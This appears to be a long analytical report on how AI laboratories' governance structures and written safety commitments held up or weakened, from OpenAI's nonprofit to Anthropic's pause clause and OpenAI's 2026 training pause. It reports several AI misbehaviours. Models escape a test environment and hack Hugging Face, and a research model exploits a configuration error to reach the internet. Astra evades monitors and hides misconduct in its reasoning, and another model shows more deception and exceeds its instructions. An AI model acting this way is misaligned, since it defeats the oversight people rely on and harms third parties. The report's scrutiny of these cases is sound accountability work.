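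Google carries advertising in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. SE Ranking found advertisements on 2.64 percent of healthcare searches there in June 2026, a much smaller share than on ChatGPT, although the two tests used different questions and can't be compared closely. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, said in January 2026 that the company had no plans for advertising in Gemini, its separate chatbot. That statement doesn't commit Google to keeping advertising out of Gemini, but income from search allows the company to delay it, as income from Facebook's other services allowed Facebook to do with WhatsApp.

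### OpenAI's nonprofit

Altman's opinions about advertising were not binding, but OpenAI's founders had also tried to protect its broader mission through its legal structure. They set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. In 2019, when it needed far more money than donors would give, it created a company that could take investment, and the nonprofit's board kept control.

In November 2023 that board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Altman told Fridman that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he called this a kind of governance failure.

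OpenAI later proposed to free its for-profit company from the nonprofit's control. It abandoned that part of its restructuring plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit. When the restructuring was completed that October, the company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27 percent.

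The foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI's directors, who can remove the chief executive. Delaware's attorney general announced further conditions that require the directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions and allow a committee of the foundation to halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before significantly changing its governance.

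This arrangement is strong on paper, but when it took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people who could remove the company's directors were mostly those same directors. There is no publicly known case of the safety committee overruling the company's managers. The clearest success so far, keeping the nonprofit in control, came after pressure from two state officials whom OpenAI could not replace.

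### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, a rule meant to keep them from profiting when a risky decision raises the share price. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees choose their successors and that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

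Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, opening the way for public investors. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. The seven co-founders hold that share through a holding company. They lose that control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

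The two devices also limit each other. The founders cannot choose most of the directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary good governance than to judging the dangers of AI.

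The Associated Press reported that the offering on November 19 raised about $81 billion, the most on record. The new shareholders have almost no control, but they can sell their shares. If the price falls, employees paid partly in stock lose money, and the founders need those employees' votes to overrule the trust. Employees can also defeat a board's decision without votes by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

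Anthropic's trust has appointed directors, but it is not publicly known to have blocked any decision. It already existed when the company dropped its pause commitment.

### Whether control by a few people protects a norm

Such devices can free managers from shareholders who want higher profits this year. An independent trust with a veto over the sale of WhatsApp could have prevented Facebook from acquiring the right to change its advertising policy. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which should weaken their personal interest in the share price. Public investors could not replace them for delaying a profitable product.

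The opposing view is that the devices only determine which few people get to decide, and that those people face the same competition as everyone else. Google's history supports this, since its founders had the votes to resist advertising but built the company on it. Sesame Workshop had no shareholders and still turned to toys and subscription channels when its grants ran short. Anthropic cited its rivals when it gave up that commitment, nine months before it had any public shareholders.

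According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand but about $800 billion in commitments for computing power, and it argued in its filing that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to automate its own research. Even a trustee who owns no stock would have to ask whether Anthropic could keep any influence over AI after falling behind. The argument that Anthropic must keep up to have influence can justify dropping almost any expensive norm, and an honest trustee may find it more persuasive than an appeal to profits.

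The evidence fits the second view better, although it covers only a few companies and the trust has had little time to act. A device that protects a general mission also leaves a lot of room for interpretation, because a company can defend either keeping or dropping a particular limit as serving the mission. Founders could instead write a single limit, such as a ban on advertising, into the company's charter and let an outside body veto any change. WhatsApp's founders could have asked for such protection in 2014, though Facebook might then have offered much less than $19 billion.

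## How AI laboratories' written safety commitments have changed

AI laboratories publish most of their safety commitments in policies that they can rewrite themselves. Comparing versions of those policies shows which commitments lasted as the companies grew, as comparing editions of the broadcasters' code does for television.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can do, and protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model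 without the company's safeguards.

The commitments were loosely worded. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company could sign it and never build a model it applied to. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. Neither version made anyone responsible for checking compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every question, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues.

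The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits its count of companies.)

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Nobody had scored the companies before they signed, so a high score doesn't show that the pledges changed anything. The first seven signers averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also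 helps to sell the models. Many passed the questions about marking sound and images because they made neither.

### Safeguards tied to a model's abilities

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was more specific. It defined AI Safety Levels based on how dangerous a model's abilities were, and set safeguards for each level. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it could build a model at a given level but could not yet put that level's safeguards in place. OpenAI published a similar framework in December.

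At the Seoul summit in May 2024, more developers agreed to write their own frameworks. They also agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

These frameworks improved on the White House pledges by stating what a developer would do if a given condition were met. But each developer chose its own thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results.

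### Counting the changes

By September 2026, seven of the twelve developers with frameworks had issued more than one numbered version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven and traced 710 commitments, counting a commitment twice if it appeared in two comparisons. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 percent) had become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Microsoft first promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, then every twelve.

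Zhu counted 173 new commitments separately, because they had no earlier version to compare with.

| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or moved | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 82% | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 93% | 26 |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 32 | 94% | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 74% | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 38% | 11 |
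| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 46% | 57 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 13 | 69% | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 15 | 73% | 9 |
| xAI, four revisions combined | 66 | 65% | 22 |

The 75 percent is a share of only the changes. Across all the revisions, about 43 percent of existing commitments became weaker, disappeared or moved, 14 percent became stronger, and 43 percent stayed materially the same.

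Google DeepMind's update to version 3.1 and Meta's revision both strengthened more commitments than they weakened. Meta's revision also added 57 commitments to the 49 that Zhu traced from the earlier version. The only other exception was an xAI revision with just four changes. Anthropic made more of the changes than any other developer, but the share is still 67 percent without it.

The count gives equal weight to every commitment, so a longer gap between Microsoft's discussions counts as much as a dropped commitment to pause. It shows which way the frameworks moved but does not measure how much protection the public lost, and some of the new commitments may protect people better than the old ones.

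Zhu also measured how much a reader could learn about the changes from the developer's own changelog or announcement. Eight of the twelve revisions had one, and xAI published none for its four. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, including additions. Readers could fully identify only 36 percent of them. For another 34 percent, the developer mentioned the kind of commitment but did not make clear what had happened to it, and it did not mention the remaining 30 percent. The share that readers could not fully identify was higher for weakened commitments (70 percent) than for strengthened ones (52 percent), though developers omitted both entirely at about the same rate.

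Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually, had the model repeat the work three times, and re-examined the 249 entries where any run disagreed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. They classed 77 and 78 percent of the changes in the sample as weakenings, compared with 85 percent under Zhu's codes, so the finding that most changes were weakenings seems reliable.

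The figures on disclosure are less reliable because the coders often disagreed about whether an announcement was clear or vague. The share of changes that developers did not mention at all fell from 53 to 30 percent after the re-examination, while the broader figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

### Anthropic's pause clause in three versions

Zhu quotes successive versions of Anthropic's pause commitment. In 2023 the company committed to pause training, delay releases or both "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. This commitment made no exception for what rivals were doing, although the policy had an escape clause elsewhere.

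Anthropic first weakened this sentence in October 2024, when Version 2.0 replaced it with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed safeguards that were not ready. Two senior officers could approve temporary measures that were quicker to put in place, provided the measures gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's changelog.

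Under version 2.2, in 2025, Anthropic still committed to a narrower pause. It would stop training a model if the model's abilities called for a stricter security standard that the company had not yet met.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, requires a delay only if Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead and whether that lead is significant.

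Suppose Anthropic has trained a highly capable model whose safeguards need three more months of work. The 2023 and 2026 wordings both require it to wait if its nearest rival is two years behind, but only the 2023 wording requires this if a rival will release a similar model in six weeks. The new clause therefore applies mainly when the company would lose least by waiting.

Version 3.0 also removed promises to delete a model's weights in some circumstances and to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions but not for this one, its largest. Its account of the changes ran to about 14,000 words, but readers could not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes from it.

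### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had already made one of its commitments depend on its competitors. Version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI disclosed this in its changelog.

The framework allows an adjustment only if OpenAI confirms that a rival has done this, announces the adjustment, and judges that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI itself decides whether the two companies' safeguards are comparable and how much risk the change would add.

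A reasonable argument for the clause is that once anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, filters on OpenAI's model prevent fewer attacks while still frustrating legitimate users. They may prevent some attacks, though, for instance if OpenAI's model is more capable or has many more users.

The drawback is that the least careful company can set the standard for the others. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI might be at 9 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4, still above the rival, if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. Other developers could then point to two weakly protected models instead of one. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 also lets deployment decisions take into account a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Its earlier version had no such provision.

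Both companies' clauses let them relax their commitments in response to competition. OpenAI's lets it weaken its safeguards after a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic's duty to delay lapses once a rival is close, however careful that rival is. OpenAI's clause is narrower in that respect and has more conditions, but Anthropic's loosens a promise to stop that few companies had made so plainly.

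### Other developers' revisions

Several other changes also protect people less than the old rules would have.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | What its own account disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A danger threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating", with double the 2020–2024 rate as an example | The same, but compared only with "historical rates" | It called its definitions "sharpened" |
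| Meta | Don't release a model whose risk is high | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | The changelog stated the change |
| OpenAI | Continue giving outside researchers and governments access to test models | Use outside evaluators at its own discretion | Nothing |
| xAI | Accept a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a standard test | Apply general criteria with a margin of security | No account published |

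Meta's change is smaller than it looks, because Meta also had to reduce high risks to a moderate level under its earlier framework, and the new one requires strong evidence that the safeguards work. Google DeepMind and xAI each replaced a number with a general description. This made their rules harder to enforce, much as a broadcaster's "meaningful effort" was harder to check than a limit of 9½ minutes.

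The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model comes close to a danger threshold. The institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI training in 2023, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026.

The two-page summary from the Future of Life Institute gives these grades for the four companies and for xAI.

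| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| xAI | D | F | D |

Anthropic's framework got the highest grade even though the company had dropped its pause commitment just over three months before the cutoff. The panel credited the framework's comparatively detailed rules and commitment to outside audits, but also asked Anthropic to restore the pause commitment. The grades alone don't show that the commitment was dropped. They also depend partly on judgment, since reviewers could choose how to weight each indicator. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

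Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that voluntary safety rules had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The index's evidence predates OpenAI's two-week training pause in August, so it does not show whether companies would act on their remaining commitments.

The index also records that, between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models and sought work with defense agencies. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

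### Anthropic's reasons for giving up its pause

Anthropic gave several reasons for version 3.0 besides the risk that less careful rivals would take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments before joining the company, defended the change on similar grounds.

The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. A model may answer difficult questions about viruses without anyone knowing whether it would help a real attacker make one. The company then can't prove that the model is safe or show the rest of the industry a danger clear enough to justify stopping.

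This is a good reason to distrust the old thresholds but a weaker reason to remove the pause, because a company could instead have written clearer thresholds or agreed to stop when the evidence was uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's panel recommended replacing qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. But a precise threshold can still measure the wrong thing, and a company that stopped at every uncertain result might seldom release anything.

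Anthropic and Karnofsky also pointed to the lack of government action. Anthropic meant the policy partly as a model for rules that would bind every developer, and if governments had adopted such rules, a pause would have put Anthropic at much less of a disadvantage to its competitors. The laws that did pass mostly required companies to disclose their safety policies and let them set their own limits.

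Their third reason was that no company could build some of the safeguards alone. Protecting model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, for example, may require government help. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop for years while it waited for that help, or interpret the requirement loosely enough to claim it had met it. It chose what it called "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable" (quoted in Zhu).

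Critics can reply that a pause commitment exists for cases where a company can't protect its model, since the company would never need to pause if safeguards were easy to build. Anthropic's better defense is that its pause would not have stopped anyone else, so the same dangerous abilities might have appeared in a rival's model a few months later. Whether that is true depends on how close the rivals are and how they would respond, and Anthropic never tried pausing.

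### The charge of a broken promise

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the companies' retreat a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Russell's description claims more than most of the documents support. Meta's framework still rules out releasing a high-risk model without strong evidence that its safeguards work, and OpenAI can weaken its safeguards only under the conditions described above. The description fits Anthropic's policy better, since the company could decide that a model lacked adequate safeguards and still release it because a rival was close, although the policy does not require this.

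The timing of the change matters more than its wording, because Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause shortly before keeping it was likely to become difficult. The company explained that it was changing the policy before it reached the higher danger levels, where the old requirements would have been hardest to meet. People who had joined or supported Anthropic because of the commitment had reason to feel misled, even though the policy had always been open to revision.

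Anthropic's defenders reply that an unrealistic promise also does harm. Williams and Freund, discussed in the opening section, preferred that the company withdraw its promise openly rather than break it later. Their argument is strongest when Anthropic is compared with xAI, which revised its framework four times without publishing an explanation.

Anthropic explained at length why it removed its pause in 2026, but not why it weakened the original sentence in 2024. A company that openly withdraws a promise when it becomes burdensome has still failed to keep it, but an honest announcement helps outsiders decide how far to trust the company's next promise.

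### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Version 3.0 replaced the pause mainly with planning and reporting duties. Anthropic has a roadmap of safeguards it intends to build, which it treats as public goals rather than firm commitments. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers from its models and explains what it is doing about them. Outside experts review some of these reports.

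A roadmap can show whether Anthropic is falling behind its plans. But missing a goal does not oblige the company to stop training, so the roadmap alone does little to replace the commitment to pause.

Anthropic's risk reports have disclosed unflattering facts about the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the report of August 14, 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors.

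The old policy, including its promise to pause, was still in force for about nine of those eleven months. Its stricter wording did not prevent the lapse, which was revealed in a report required by the looser policy. This is good evidence that reporting is valuable, although a company could publish such reports and also keep a pause commitment.

The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also covered an unreleased model that the company had no plans to sell. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other problems disclosed in the August report, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. He was skeptical of the reports at first but came to value them. He also notes that Anthropic's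 Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not.

Outside reviewers have examined parts of the reports anyway. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI models, reviewed the first report's argument that there was little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating AI research. METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

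In October, METR staff reviewed the August report's assessment of misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' still-limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

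Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. A review that the company can block is still weaker than an independent audit, because the public might never hear of one with a worse result.

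The terms were better for the next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and a large amount of other internal data. It could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether they affected the findings.

METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of this threshold among the policy changes since the previous report, and Zhu's records show that the company revised the matching threshold in a separate compliance document on June 8 and July 24.

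These revisions may have had good technical reasons, since nobody had measured the automation of AI research before. But a company that sets the threshold, revises it and judges whether its models have crossed it has a great deal of control over the result. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic delay a model. METR's October finding makes that limit more important, since risk that is low mainly because a model's abilities are limited is likely to rise as those abilities improve.

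## When AI laboratories have paid to keep a commitment

A promise to hold back a dangerous model is tested only when keeping the promise means giving up time, computing power, revenue or a contract. AI laboratories have rarely faced that test. The best-documented case is OpenAI's in the summer of 2026.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force that summer, required safeguards against a "High" model's abilities before release. A "Critical" model needed them during development too, because it could do serious damage before anyone outside the company used it. In cybersecurity, a model was Critical if it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

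OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Until it specified them, the framework required it to "halt further development". OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

The rule left unclear whether development must stop when a model only might be Critical, though another passage called for extra safeguards on models "forecasted to reach" that level. Because a halt lasts only until someone specifies a standard, it could end the day they write one. An internal committee makes recommendations on such questions, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

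### From the first notice to the release

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a different model that was not involved in the break-in. It paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent.

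Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a larger step. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, and that work on customer products had continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after the new security requirements were in place, according to its September 1 post. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first notice.

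| Framework of April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Astra reached Critical under the old version |
| Halt development until a Critical standard exists | Paused some training, plus Astra work that missed the new controls, and continued the rest |
| Add safeguards during development if a model may reach Critical | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring from August 7 |
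| Release only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Decided that they did, and limited access to the strongest hacking abilities |

On a strict reading, OpenAI broke the second rule, because development of Astra never stopped completely. The company's best defense is that in early August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and by the time it was sure, it had matching safeguards. That is a fair reading of an unclear rule, but it means that OpenAI decided what a Critical model needed while it was waiting to release one. OpenAI could have avoided this by updating the framework beforehand.

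Nobody outside OpenAI had the power to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's own evidence was mixed. In tests modeled on the break-in, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited hacking help, up from 59 percent for the earlier model. About one attempt in twelve got past the model's refusals, leaving OpenAI's other filters to catch it.

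On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Its written reasoning was less likely than the earlier model's to reveal misconduct. OpenAI argued that Astra was also less likely to misbehave. That may be right, but the company had just spent heavily on monitoring that the new model was better able to evade.

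### What the pause cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.1% of the $14 billion OpenAI had projected it would lose by the end of the year.

Monitoring is a longer-lasting expense. OpenAI put it at roughly 20 percent of the computing used by the work being monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine", which is too high because OpenAI does not monitor everything its computers do. If monitored work took up 40 percent of a company's computing, monitoring would add 8 percent to the total. Since the release, OpenAI has also had to monitor customers'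 use of Astra with tools, so its monitoring expense rises with sales.

The limits on access also cost OpenAI some revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of income, but would at first give only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced abilities in that field. OpenAI planned to widen access later, so it was delaying much of this revenue rather than giving it up.

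Some of these measures would not have put OpenAI behind its rivals. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had built a similar system, which blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. When two companies both pay for monitoring, neither gains much advantage over the other. Anthropic did not match the training pause, however. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that, days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made one unnecessary.

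### Why OpenAI paused

The written rule best explains what OpenAI did on August 7. The notice cited the framework, and the trigger was the kind of test result that the framework describes. The rule explains the training pause much less well. OpenAI later said that it paused training after the break-in to secure the systems in which models train. The pause also covered models other than Astra, whereas a company that was only applying the rule would have stopped only Astra.

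OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. But according to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company seems unlikely to have expanded its monitoring so quickly if nothing had gone wrong.

Fear of legal liability probably mattered too, though there is less evidence for it. The break-in had harmed other companies, and California later sued. In May, OpenAI (2026) had already published a separate document on its duties under Californian and European rules. It said that the Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law required, which suggests that it did not see the pause commitment as a legal duty.

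A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, and there is no public sign that any official ordered it. But the administration was preparing a process for reviewing models before release, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a growing effort in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. American broadcasters cut their advertising to children in similar circumstances in the early 1970s, while the FCC was considering a ban.

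Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would also have lost more researchers without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

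These explanations can all be partly true. The break-in seems to have been the main cause of the training pause, while the framework gave OpenAI a public standard it could use to explain how it handled Astra. A company without a framework might still have stopped to fix its security, but it would have had less reason to tell anyone that its next model was close to a danger threshold.

### A second pause and a canceled release

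OpenAI's decisions in September fit this account. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. An incident again prompted the pause, since no model had crossed a new danger threshold, but this time the monitoring that OpenAI had paid for in August detected the problem.

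OpenAI also confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, where it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI gave up the release even though the framework's thresholds, which concern what a model can do rather than how it behaves, would not clearly have blocked it on their own.

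*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The decision was also a smaller sacrifice than it might appear, because customers waited only weeks for a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November.

The rewritten framework has taken longer than the restarted training run. OpenAI announced the plan to rewrite it on August 18, saying it needed an approach that extended beyond the current framework. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to document its safety case before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, but said OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In mid-November, OpenAI was still rating GPT-6.2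 Astra on the old scale of High and Critical. Its practice had become stricter before its written rules did, the reverse of what usually happened with the television code. Until OpenAI writes the new practices down, it can relax them without anyone being able to point to a broken commitment.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic had faced a milder test the year before. On May 22, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, including filters against biological weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them but, like OpenAI with Astra, could not rule this out, and it chose to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

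The safeguards required extra computing power and caused users some annoyance. Anthropic's researchers had reported earlier that year that a research version of the filters added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run a model and increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. The filters Anthropic released may have had smaller drawbacks, and the company is not known to have delayed the model to build them.

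Anthropic spent real money on the commitment but did not carry out its original plan in full. About a week before the release, when the security standard for this level would apply, it eased one of the harder requirements so that it no longer had to protect its models against the most sophisticated insiders. It also left the filters off its contractors' conversations for eleven months.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

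Anthropic risked far more in a dispute with the US Defense Department. In July 2025 it had won a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded the freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to give up the two limits.

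On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that also discourages military contractors from using its models. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

Anthropic sued. On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures in a preliminary ruling. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. But in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

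The $200 million contract was a small part of the cost. Spread over two years, it comes to about 0.3 percent of what Anthropic was earning in the first half of 2026. Losing every customer that also sells to the military would have been much worse. The government threatened Anthropic for keeping a norm, whereas in the children's media cases the threat of government action usually gave companies a reason to keep one. The threat against Anthropic turned a narrow limit on two uses into a risk to a large part of its business.

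Anthropic refused the department's demand in the same week that it dropped its pause commitment. Its leaders, investors and legal structure were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain why it kept one limit and not the other. Its fear of falling behind is a better explanation. Losing government business would hurt Anthropic but would not stop it from building models as good as its rivals', whereas a long pause might have. The military limits were also easier to apply. Anthropic could tell that a contract allowing any lawful use went beyond them, but it could not easily tell when a model was dangerous enough to require a pause. The public refusal may also have won the company some customers and recruits, offsetting part of the loss.

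### Google's pledge on weapons

Google gave up a broader limit under less direct pressure. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon, it let that contract lapse. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Withdrawing may have cost Google less than the contract's value suggests, since it also said it lacked some required government certifications, and most observers expected Amazon to win.

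In February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue from its AI principles. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The new principles refer to international law and human rights, a much vaguer test than a ban on weapons.

By then, several of Google's rivals had begun to loosen their own rules on military work. Google's pledge excluded a whole kind of business, so the company gave up more potential revenue as governments spent more on AI. Anthropic's limits excluded only two uses and let it sell to the military for everything else, so they cost much less to keep in an ordinary year.

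### Which costs companies accept

| Commitment | What keeping it cost | How long the cost lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule for Critical models | Delayed training and restricted sales | Weeks for training, longer for monitoring | Partly followed |
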